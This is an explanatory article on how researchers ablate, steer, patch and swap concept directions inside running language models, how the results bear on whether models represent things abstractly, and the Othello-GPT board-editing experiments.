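# Changing concepts inside running language models, and what the results show about abstraction

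## How researchers change a language model's activations while it runs

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. To produce the next word, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, whose meanings nobody chose in advance. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these numbers mean. They read the activations, and they also change them partway through a computation to see how the answer changes.

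These experiments bear on a dispute about whether language models represent anything abstractly or only handle surface patterns in text. If a model has an internal representation of a concept, separate from any particular wording, then researchers should be able to remove, strengthen or replace it, and the results should be predictable. The techniques are fairly simple, and most consist of adding and subtracting vectors.

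### From text to a prediction

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The splits can fall in places a reader would not expect. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets non-experts try these experiments, notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A model then turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a series of processing stages called layers.

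At every token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector but adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update in a form that amounts to this, leaving aside a rescaling step:

h_mid = h_old + attention(h_old)

h_new = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

The attention part gathers information only from the same token and earlier ones. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each token separately and often retrieves facts. The vector at one layer and one token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs again.

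Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which has no marker separating what a researcher inserts from what the model computed. Layer 21 can therefore use whatever a researcher inserts at layer 20, and attention can carry it to later tokens.

Researchers can also apply the final matrix early, at an intermediate layer, to see which tokens the activation there is closest to. This way of reading activations is called the logit lens. In a demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 activation at "Tower".

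### Why directions

An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Concepts are often easier to find as directions in this space than as individual numbers (neurons), because neurons tend to respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to people. If v is a vector of length 1 in a concept's direction, the dot product h·v measures how far the activation h extends in that direction, which tracks how strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares these directions to sliders, thousands of which move at once for each input.

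The idea draws heavily on a 2013 finding about word vectors in an earlier kind of language model. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction stood for gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, warn against overinterpreting such results. One well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on tests of such analogies but less than 30% on a larger test.

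The general claim is now called the linear representation hypothesis. Its strong version, that every concept a network uses corresponds to a direction, is false. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition lie along a spiral. The weak version is that some concepts are directions, and Lee and colleagues list a good deal of support for it, including directions for sentiment, grammatical number, and the latitude and longitude of places. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a direction for relations that come up often in text, such as country to capital, but none for rare ones, such as company to chief executive. So when an intervention along a direction fails, the model may still have the concept but represent it in some other shape.

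A space of 4,000 dimensions can hold only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains unproven for large language models. If it is right, adding one concept can also add a little of another, because nearly perpendicular directions still overlap slightly. For example, if two concept directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1, adding 5 units of the first also adds half a unit of the second.

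### Finding a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. A researcher collects texts with and without the concept, runs the model on both sets, averages the activations for each set, and takes the difference. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) use honesty as an example in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. Some prompts instruct the model to be honest, others instruct it to lie, and the difference between the average activations is an honesty direction.

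A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, trained on labelled examples. It learns a vector w such that a high value of h·w, where h is the model's activation vector, predicts that the concept is present. Researchers can then use w as the concept direction.

Sparse features need no labels at the outset. Here researchers train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, to take in an activation and rebuild it as a weighted sum of directions drawn from a large dictionary. Training minimises

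‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …),

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and the a's are the weights on the dictionary directions. The second term penalises the use of many directions at once, so that only a few are active for any given token. Only afterwards do researchers look at which texts activate a feature most and give it a name.

Simpler methods sometimes work better than more elaborate ones. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 500 concepts per task and 144 training examples for each concept. The difference of averages beat sparse autoencoders both at detecting concepts and at changing the model's output, and asking for the concept in the prompt changed the output best. These results weaken the case for using sparse autoencoders to control a model, but they still have one advantage for research because they can find concepts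 that nobody thought to look for.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes something from the activations. For a concept direction v of length 1, the new activation is

h − (h·v)v.

If an activation has three numbers, h = (3, 1, 2), and the concept's direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then the strength of the concept is h·v = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6v = (1.56, 2.08, 0) from h leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2). The dot product of this vector with v is zero, so none of the concept remains along that direction. Everything at right angles to v, including the third number, stays the same.

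Researchers also ablate whole components, for example by setting the output of one attention unit to zero. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider it slightly more principled to replace the output with its average over a dataset, since zero has no special meaning inside the network.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h + αv.

With α = 5, the example becomes (3, 1, 2) + (3, 4, 0) = (6, 5, 2), and the strength of the concept rises from 2.6 to 7.6. A negative α weakens the concept. Unlike ablation, which always sets the strength to zero, steering with a given α changes it by the same amount in every activation. For example, α = −2.6 cancels the concept in this activation, but in one where the strength was 1, it would lower the strength to −1.6.

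The experimenter must choose α and the layers and tokens at which to apply the change. If α is too small, the change has no effect, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Wu and colleagues therefore had a language model grade each steered answer on whether it contained the concept, whether it still responded to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. They combined the grades with a harmonic mean, so a very poor grade on any one made the combined score low.

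### Activation patching and concept swaps

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect, and needs no concept direction. Lincroft and colleagues use "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs the second to record the normal answer. The researcher then runs the second prompt again, overwriting the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the saved activation carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer. Repeating this for every layer and token produces a map of where the information is at each stage.

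The map depends on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation at "Colosseum" holds many pieces of information at once, including that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and which landmark it names. Patching from a prompt about the Louvre isolates the landmark, patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum isolates the language, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" isolates which attribute the model retrieves.

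The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from a successful run into a failing one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from a failing run into a successful one tests whether the activation it replaces is necessary. Suppose a later part of the model produces the right answer only when two earlier parts, A and B, both supply the right information. Copying A's correct activation into the failing run doesn't fix the answer, because B's is still wrong, but copying A's faulty activation into the successful run makes the answer wrong. If either A or B alone is enough, A's correct activation fixes the failing run, and its faulty activation leaves the successful run's answer unchanged.

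Patching a whole activation carries over everything that differs between the two runs at that point, known or unknown. A concept swap is narrower. It exchanges the strengths of two concept directions and leaves the rest alone. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, gives the procedure exactly. Put the two directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V. Compute the two strengths c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, an operation that keeps the overlap between the directions from counting twice. Exchange the two entries of c to get c′, and set the new activation to

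h + V(c′ − c).

To continue the example, let the second direction be (0, 0, 1). It is at right angles to v, so the two strengths are the activation's dot products with the two directions, 2.6 and 2. After the swap they are 2 and 2.6, and the activation is (2.64, 0.52, 2.6). In a real experiment, the first concept is usually strong and the second nearly absent, and the swap reverses this.

In one trial, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer", but when they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" in its activations at every token, it answered "Rugby". They found these directions with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a method that finds, for each token, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to say that token now or later.

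### Information that is present and information that is used

Researchers change activations to test whether a model uses a concept, because a probe that reads the concept from the activations shows only that the information is there. Later layers may never use it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that correlates with the concept, as word frequency does with part of speech, or it may have memorised its training examples. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard check for memorisation by training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its score from the first probe's. This improves the probe but doesn't test whether the model uses the information.

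In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information present in its activations. They studied BERT, an older Google model that predicts words from the context on both sides. For each of several grammatical properties, they trained a probe on BERT's final activations, removed the direction it found, and repeated this with new probes until none could recover the property. Then they measured how accurately BERT still predicted words, compared with about 94% before any removal.

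| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

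A probe could detect the start of a phrase quite reliably (always guessing the more common answer would have scored 59%), but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance on the task. Performance fell by 32 points when coarse part of speech was removed, though the probe detected that property only somewhat more accurately. Across the properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance for the task.

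*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found the same gap with finer tools. It took a probe that distinguishes true from false statements and broke its direction down into sparse features. The features that best matched the direction were generally not the ones that drove the model's answers. Selecting features by their activity as well as their match changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as selecting by match alone.

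A model may use information even if removing it does no harm. Barez and colleagues note that a second copy may survive elsewhere, or another route through the network may take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components restored about 70% of the lost effect. Elazar and colleagues, who removed information about phrase boundaries from BERT, suggest that the model may already have used it in earlier layers.

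### Controls

Any change to an activation can disturb a model, even if the change is unrelated to the concept being studied. The last column of the table shows how misleading this can be. Removing the directions for grammatical relations reduced word prediction accuracy from 94% to 7%, but removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12%, so almost any removal on that scale would have badly damaged the model. For coarse part of speech, removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, while removing the part-of-speech directions lowered it by 32. This is much better evidence that the model uses the concept to predict words.

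A single random baseline is not enough, however. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that results vary widely between random draws. Keeping as few as three randomly chosen directions and removing the rest could match the full model or fall far short of it. A researcher who draws only once could by chance dismiss a real effect, or presumably accept a spurious one.

For steering and swaps, the control must also change the activation by the same amount. Steering with α = 5 moves an activation by a distance of 5, so a fair control moves it by 5 in another direction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a stricter test, in which researchers split Claude's full vector for a concept into the part that the J-lens directions could account for and the remainder. They ran swaps with each part, scaling the changes to equal size so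 that size could not explain any difference in the results. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the J-lens part and 5% with the remainder.

As a further control, researchers can test the model on tasks that the concept should not affect. If suppressing "Rome" also makes a model worse at arithmetic, the intervention has damaged the model more generally, and a wrong answer about Italy is weak evidence about the concept. The fluency and instruction grades of Wu and colleagues serve a similar purpose. So does the coherence check in *Decodability is Not Causality*, which guards against counting a garbled answer as a change in the model's judgment of what is true.

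Finally, researchers can restore the information they removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the full sequence of findings that supports a claim that a model uses some information: the information is present, removing it hurts performance, removing the same amount at random hurts less, and restoring it brings performance close to its original level. In the BERT experiments, restoring coarse part of speech brought word prediction up to 97%, slightly above its original level. Restoring grammatical relations brought it only to 74%, which suggests that the removal had also taken out other information.

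An experiment can pass these checks and still leave questions about what its results mean. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of method and measure can change the conclusion, and that some ways of corrupting a prompt may push a model into states it would not normally enter.

### Temporary changes and permanent ones

All four interventions last only as long as the run. They don't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how each layer transforms its input, so the next prompt gets an unaltered model. Fine-tuning and weight editing, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), adjust some of the weights step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples, and the change persists. Researchers can use the same discovery to make a temporary or a lasting change. For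 example, they can add an honesty direction to the activations during a single answer or, as Wehner and colleagues describe, use it as a target for training an add-on to the weights that makes the model more truthful from then on.

Changing a model's activations helps show what it already represents, whereas retraining may teach it something new. The weights stay fixed in an activation experiment, so if researchers insert "Rugby" and the model gives a sensible answer about rugby, its later layers must be using what they had already learned.

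The argument is weaker when the direction was found by searching for a desired output. The supervised steering vector, one of the methods Wu and colleagues tested, leaves the model's weights unchanged but trains a vector to make the wanted responses as likely as possible. Such a vector shows that the output can be changed, but it may not correspond to anything the model computes without intervention. A difference of average activations at least starts from activations that occurred in ordinary runs.

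## The claim that language models cannot represent things abstractly

Sceptics about language models deny different things. Some hold that a system trained on text cannot learn meaning, however well it performs. Others make claims that evidence could settle: that models recombine what they have read, that they have no internal model of the world, or that they cannot apply an idea to unfamiliar problems. Changing a concept inside a model tests some of these claims much better than others.

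### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn ...". Form here means the text itself. A language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contain only the forms, so the model has nothing from which to learn the meanings. On this argument, a larger model or more text would not help, because the data would still contain only forms. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of these debates by Millière and Buckner (2026), traces the problem to Stevan Harnad's 1990 argument that nobody could learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, because each definition leads only to more words.

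Bender, Gebru and colleagues extended the argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). People who talk to each other have something they want to convey and some idea of what the listener knows. The paper argues that a language model has neither, nor "any model of the world". It calls such a model a stochastic parrot, a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine, and argues that readers supply the meaning when the result seems coherent. It also cites evidence that models of BERT's generation had scored well on tests of language understanding partly by using accidental cues in the questions.

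Bender still maintains her position. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, classes language models as machines for generating synthetic media and denies that "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, advise describing these systems by what people build and use them to do, and avoiding "aggrandizing metaphors about cognition". Following this advice would presumably mean dropping much of the vocabulary of interpretability research.

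### Memorised text and shallow patterns

The simplest alternative to abstraction is memorisation. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a huge database. Language models do memorise some passages word for word, but as Millière and Buckner point out, they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and their capacity to memorise is limited. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) argues that a model able to store only a small fraction of its training text needs some other way to guess the missing word in a physics textbook, and he thinks such guessing requires semantics. This argument works well against Blockhead but less well against the idea that models store many shallow regularities, which also take up less room than the text.

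A more careful sceptic says that models interpolate, so they succeed only on problems that resemble their training examples. The main evidence is that a trivial change to a question's wording or structure can make performance collapse. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati is a prominent defender of this view. In 2025, he and his colleagues studied models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. As Millière and Buckner report, the validity of the written steps can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is right, and models trained on nonsensical steps sometimes do better. These findings undermine the written steps as evidence of reasoning, but they don't show what happens in the activations, where a model might work something out without writing it down.

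Millière and Buckner sharpen the contrast with abstraction using a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Some computations depend on their particular content, such as a learned habit of producing "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", while others apply the same procedure to any content, such as the rule that if P implies Q and P is true, then Q is true. Models seem capable of both. In one experiment, models trained only on text in which subject and verb stood next to each other still made them agree when many words came between, which a habit tied to neighbouring words would not produce. In another, researchers found a general mechanism for syllogisms, but the model's knowledge of the world could override it when the logical conclusion was factually false. So a model can contain an abstract procedure and still give an answer that looks like pattern matching.

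### World models and human-like abstraction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, have long argued that language models lack adequate world models. Marcus has pointed to chatbots that can recite the rules of chess but still make illegal moves. LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the physical world for a system to learn how that world works by predicting words.

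Whether they are right depends heavily on what a world model is. Millière and Buckner start from a minimal definition, in which a world model is a representation of the things in a system's surroundings that preserves the relations between them and affects what the system does. A person's mental map of a city qualifies if it gets the layout roughly right and the person uses it to choose a route. A stricter definition could also require the map to be consistent everywhere, or the person to be able to imagine trying out routes before setting off. A model trained on the board game Othello appears to meet the minimal definition, though later tests cast doubt on its consistency. Søgaard instead asks for a broad network of concepts with recognisable relations, such as the relation that lets a person infer from "she bought a car" that she bought a vehicle. He thinks language models clearly have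 world models by that standard, but Marcus and LeCun are asking for more.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy in people and machines, and François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, focus on abstraction itself. Each of Chollet's ARC puzzles, first published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Mitchell and a colleague tested analogies between strings of letters, then repeated the test with the alphabet in a different order. People handled the change much better than the language models of the time. A model that had grasped "the next letter" as an idea should have had little trouble with a new order.

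But people are sensitive to content too. They are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism if they believe its conclusion, and Millière and Buckner cite work showing the same bias in language models. If people can reason despite this bias, the bias does not by itself show that a model cannot.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Mitchell's and Chollet's tests measure behaviour, specifically which problems a model can solve. The claims that models only match patterns and that they lack world models are about how models work internally, although most of the evidence for them is behavioural. Bender and Koller's claim about meaning concerns how words relate to the world.

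The behavioural evidence is mixed. Millière and Buckner report that the best models increasingly solve competition mathematics problems that require valid step-by-step proofs, and can match or beat people on other complex reasoning problems. Yet such models have also failed on variations of trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. The proofs are evidence against a blanket claim that models fail at demanding reasoning, but the failures suggest that familiar wording can mislead them.

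Even a valid proof does not show how the model found it. Linguists have run into this problem with grammar. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) acknowledge in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that models can be right for the wrong reasons. A program that only counts short word sequences does fairly well on parts of one well-known grammar test. Some linguists, including Noam Chomsky, go further and argue that neural networks could learn to approximate anything, so their success with language is uninformative. Futrell and Mahowald compare this argument to the criticism that Ptolemy could fit any planet's path by adding enough circles upon circles, so a good fit did not show why planets move as they do.

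Behaviour can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is 64 times lower. The second probability is lower because the sentence contains rarer words, so the result doesn't show that the model has no grasp of grammar. A fairer test compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". In such tests, GPT-2 nearly always gives the correct verb the higher probability.

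How models learn doesn't settle whether they can represent things abstractly, either. Millière and Buckner describe a "redescription fallacy", in which someone reasons that because training rewards next-word prediction, prediction is all a model does. Training selects whatever internal processes improve the predictions, and these could include abstract ones. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether they do.

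### A claim that no intervention could refute

If researchers found an activation for rain that a model used in every language, in weather forecasts, poems and advice about umbrellas, they could test it by replacing it with an activation for snow. Even if every answer changed appropriately, Bender and Koller could accept both findings and still reply that the model has never had any contact with rain.

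Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of meaning. Inferential meaning consists of relations between expressions, such as the step from "car" to "vehicle", while referential meaning connects words to things. An intervention can show that a concept plays the right part in a model's inferences, but not that it refers to anything outside the model. Søgaard suspects that most people who say models have only syntax would, if pressed, grant them inferential meaning and deny them reference.

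Philosophers have offered several accounts of how a model's words might refer:

- Words may refer through their history. A speaker can use "Aristotle" to talk about Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him, because the use traces back through other speakers to the man himself. A model trained on human text might inherit such links.
- Meaning may come from a concept's place among other concepts. "Justice" has no object to point to, and "perpetual motion machine" has none at all, yet both are meaningful.
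- Later training may supply the connection. When human raters reward factual accuracy, they may select internal states for how well these track the world.

None of these accounts depends on activations alone. Søgaard considers a model that this later training leaves unchanged because it was already as good as it could be. On the third account, only the version after training would refer to things, even though the two versions would be identical in every number. He takes this odd consequence as a reason to reject the account. Every possible experiment would also give the same result on both versions, so intervention cannot show which one refers to things.

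The stochastic parrots paper is more open to challenge from experiments, because it also makes a claim about mechanism. Whether a model combines word forms without any model of the world depends partly on what its activations do. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) reply to the arguments from grounding, parroting and memorisation, and conclude that language models do have robust internal representations. They use interpretability experiments to show that activations carry information about the world and affect what the model does. A sceptic who regards contact with the world as essential can accept those experiments and still reject the conclusion.

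### When an activation counts as a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a representation. Philosophers expect more, and Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned their expectations into tests for language models. She proposed three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural:

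1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activation can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A probe can test for information. Let Z be the property and h the activation. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average error, measured in the same units, cannot be lower than H(Z | h) on the full range of inputs. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average error of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

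Use requires an intervention. Harding's idea is to reduce the information about Z in the activation, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the model does worse. This is harder than it sounds, because nobody knows how the later layers read the information. She therefore asks that the change make every plausible probe less certain. If a is the change and g a probe, then

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

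must hold for every accurate probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers, for example probes that are linear and no larger than necessary. If a probe gave "singular" a probability of 95% before the change and 50% afterwards, its uncertainty would rise from about 0.29 bits to 1 bit.

It is also difficult to change one property without altering others. Harding considers the sentence "The man with the children [blank] at us", where the model should prefer "waves" to "wave". The activation may carry both the number of each noun and the grammatical structure that shows which noun is the subject. If a change meant to remove number also damages the structure, the model may choose "wave" because of that damage, and the experimenter will wrongly attribute the choice to the loss of number.

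A representation, unlike a mere cause, can be wrong. Millière and Buckner give the philosophers' example of a frog with a brain state that flies usually trigger and bees occasionally do. If the state represents whatever triggers it, then it represents "fly or bee" and can never be wrong. To say that the frog has mistaken a bee for a fly, one has to say what the state is for, usually by appeal to evolution or, in a language model, to training. Researchers can then test for error by intervening on the model. Harding imagines that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could check whether a probe reads "verb" from the activation, change the activation so that the probe reads "noun", and see whether BERT now classifies the sentence as grammatical. If it does, the wrong part of speech probably caused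 the error.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues for dropping the third criterion because misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. It also objects that Harding's account is less general because it ties representation to one task at a time. Harding chose this restriction to avoid the dispute about contact with the world. The second objection matters more for abstraction, because a concept that a model could use in only one task would hardly be abstract.

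There is broader agreement that information must be of use to the system to count as a representation. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across several fields, notes that information has no role in producing or explaining behaviour if it cannot reach the parts of a system that would act on it. Millière and Buckner also require that altering a representation change behaviour in an intelligible way related to its content. For example, removing a model's representation of "singular" should disturb verb agreement, and swapping it for "plural" should produce plural verbs, an error that random damage is unlikely to cause.

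### Five tests of abstraction

A model could meet all of Harding's criteria with something quite superficial, such as a record that the last word was "Sunday". The following five tests describe what else abstraction requires. A person thinking about the days of the week would pass them all.

1. Invariance across wordings: the person understands "Sunday" and "the day before Monday" as the same day.
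2. Absence from input and output: on a Friday, someone asks whether the bank will be open the day after tomorrow, and the person says no. "Sunday" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the person had to think of it.
3. Reuse by different operations: having worked out that it will be Sunday, the person can also say which bus timetable applies and what day comes next.
4. Actual use: a calendar on the wall may show the right day without anyone looking at it. If somebody changes it to Wednesday and the person's answers stay the same, the person wasn't using it.
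5. Extension to new cases: told that a museum in an unfamiliar town closes on Sundays, the person knows at once not to go that day.

Each test rules out a different superficial explanation. A model that only associates certain words fails the first, and one that only passes words along from the prompt fails the second. Extension most directly tests the claim that models interpolate, provided the new case is unlike the training data. None of the tests requires contact with the world, so passing them all would not answer Bender and Koller's argument.

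### What each account predicts

Researchers could put the bank question to a language model and swap its internal concept of Sunday for Wednesday partway through. If the model answers from surface patterns, its computation has no intermediate day of the week for the swap to change. The direction that researchers labelled "Sunday" might then do nothing, or only make the word "Sunday" more likely to appear. If the model works out the day and then uses it, it should answer as if the day were Wednesday.

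| Question, with Sunday swapped for Wednesday | If the model matches surface patterns | If it uses an abstract concept |
|---|---|---|
| Will the bank be open the day after tomorrow? | "No" as before, the stray word "Wednesday", or nonsense | "Yes" |
| The same question in different words | An effect only in some wordings | "Yes" again |
| What day follows the day after tomorrow? | "Monday" as before, or "Wednesday" | "Thursday" |
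| Will a library that opens only on Wednesdays, by a rule invented for the prompt, be open then? | No consistent change | "Yes" |
| What is 17 plus 5? | No change, unless the swap causes general damage | "22" as before |

The third question is the most revealing. A model that can answer only "Yes" or "No" has an even chance of changing "No" to "Yes" by accident, but "Thursday" is one of seven days and is neither of the swapped concepts. Some later part of the model has to take Wednesday as input and find the next day to produce that answer.

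Real results may well fall between the two columns. A swap might work for banks and buses but fail for the invented library, which would suggest that the model uses separate rules, each tied to familiar cases. A complete failure would be less conclusive, since the swap may have missed the concept. A model may also use an abstract concept for one kind of question and a shortcut for another, so a result about the days of the week might not hold for arithmetic or geography.

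## Othello-GPT: editing a board the model was never shown

Board games suit this kind of experiment because anyone who knows the rules can work out the exact position from the list of moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello games. They gave it no boards or rules. If the model learned only which moves tend to follow which, it should have no internal representation of the board for a researcher to edit.

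### Learning from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, starting from four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can change several squares, and a disc may change colour many times in a game. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the previous move.

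Each token names a square, such as C5. There are 60 tokens because the four centre squares are always full. The model is never told that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned to play legally rather than well. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained model.

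Memorising whole games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Reading the board

To look for a board inside the model, the researchers trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for a model with random weights. Probes with an extra layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for random weights.

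But a more powerful probe can also do more of the computation itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probe, rather than the model, may have computed the board, in which case the activations might hold only a record of the moves.

### Changing one disc

A made-up position shows what an edit should do. Suppose black opens with C5, where the letter gives the row and the number the column. It is now white's turn, and the middle of the board looks like this:

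| | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | – | – | – |
| C | – | black | – |
| D | black | black | – |
| E | white | black | – |
| F | – | – | – |

White has three legal moves: C4 traps the disc on D4, C6 traps D5, and E6 traps E5. In each case, the trapped disc lies between the new disc and white's only existing disc, on E4.

If we now change D4 from black to white in the activations but leave the list of moves alone, C4 should become illegal, because the disc on D4 is already white. B6, D6 and F6 should become legal, because each lines up with the new white disc on D4, with one black disc (C5, D5 or E5) in between. C6 and E6 should stay legal. No real game can reach the edited board. It has five discs, so only one move has been made, and every opening move leaves four black discs and one white.

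Li and colleagues made such edits by adjusting the activation at the latest move in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x.

Here x is the activation, L measures how far the probe's output is from the edited board, and α sets the size of the step. Unlike probe training, this procedure keeps the probe fixed and adjusts the activations to fit it.

Editing a single layer was not enough. In one case the researchers flipped C4, but at the next layer the probe read the original colour again, presumably because that layer had used information the edit had not changed. So they repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards, and the new colour eventually persisted. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper, on which several layers write parts of the board while others are already using it.

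To score an edit, the researchers took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board. They then counted the illegal moves among these predictions and the legal moves missing from them. In the example, if the edit did nothing, the top five predictions would be C4, C6, E6 and two squares with very low probabilities. If those two were also illegal, the score would be six errors, from three illegal moves included and three legal moves missing.

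The edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 across 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, and from 2.59 to 0.06 across 1,000 positions that it cannot.

The unreachable positions matter most because no legal game produces them. When an edit creates a reachable board, it might merely put the model into the state it would be in after some other game, and the model could then predict whatever usually follows that game. This explanation doesn't work for an unreachable board. These positions also address much of the concern about the probe. If the activations held only a record of moves, an edit could at most make it look like the record of a different legal game, which could not produce an unreachable board.

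### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the model represents the board linearly, with discs encoded as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is. Li and colleagues had concluded that the representation was nonlinear because their probes tested for black and white discs instead.

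The model represents discs as mine or yours, which makes their colour hard for a linear probe to read. Let s be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then s × t, where 1 means black. A linear probe can add s and t but cannot multiply them, so it can fail to read the colour even when s is clear. Linear probes for black and white reached about 75% accuracy, while linear probes for mine and yours reached 99.6%. The mine-and-yours scheme also suits the game, because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

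A probe can get part of its score just from knowing where players have placed discs. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimated how well a linear probe could do with that knowledge alone, ignoring every change of colour. When discs were labelled mine and yours, this baseline was 80.3%, and a probe on the activations scored 98.6%. When they were labelled black and white, the baseline was 76.2% and the probe scored 74.5%, so it had found nothing beyond the placement of discs.

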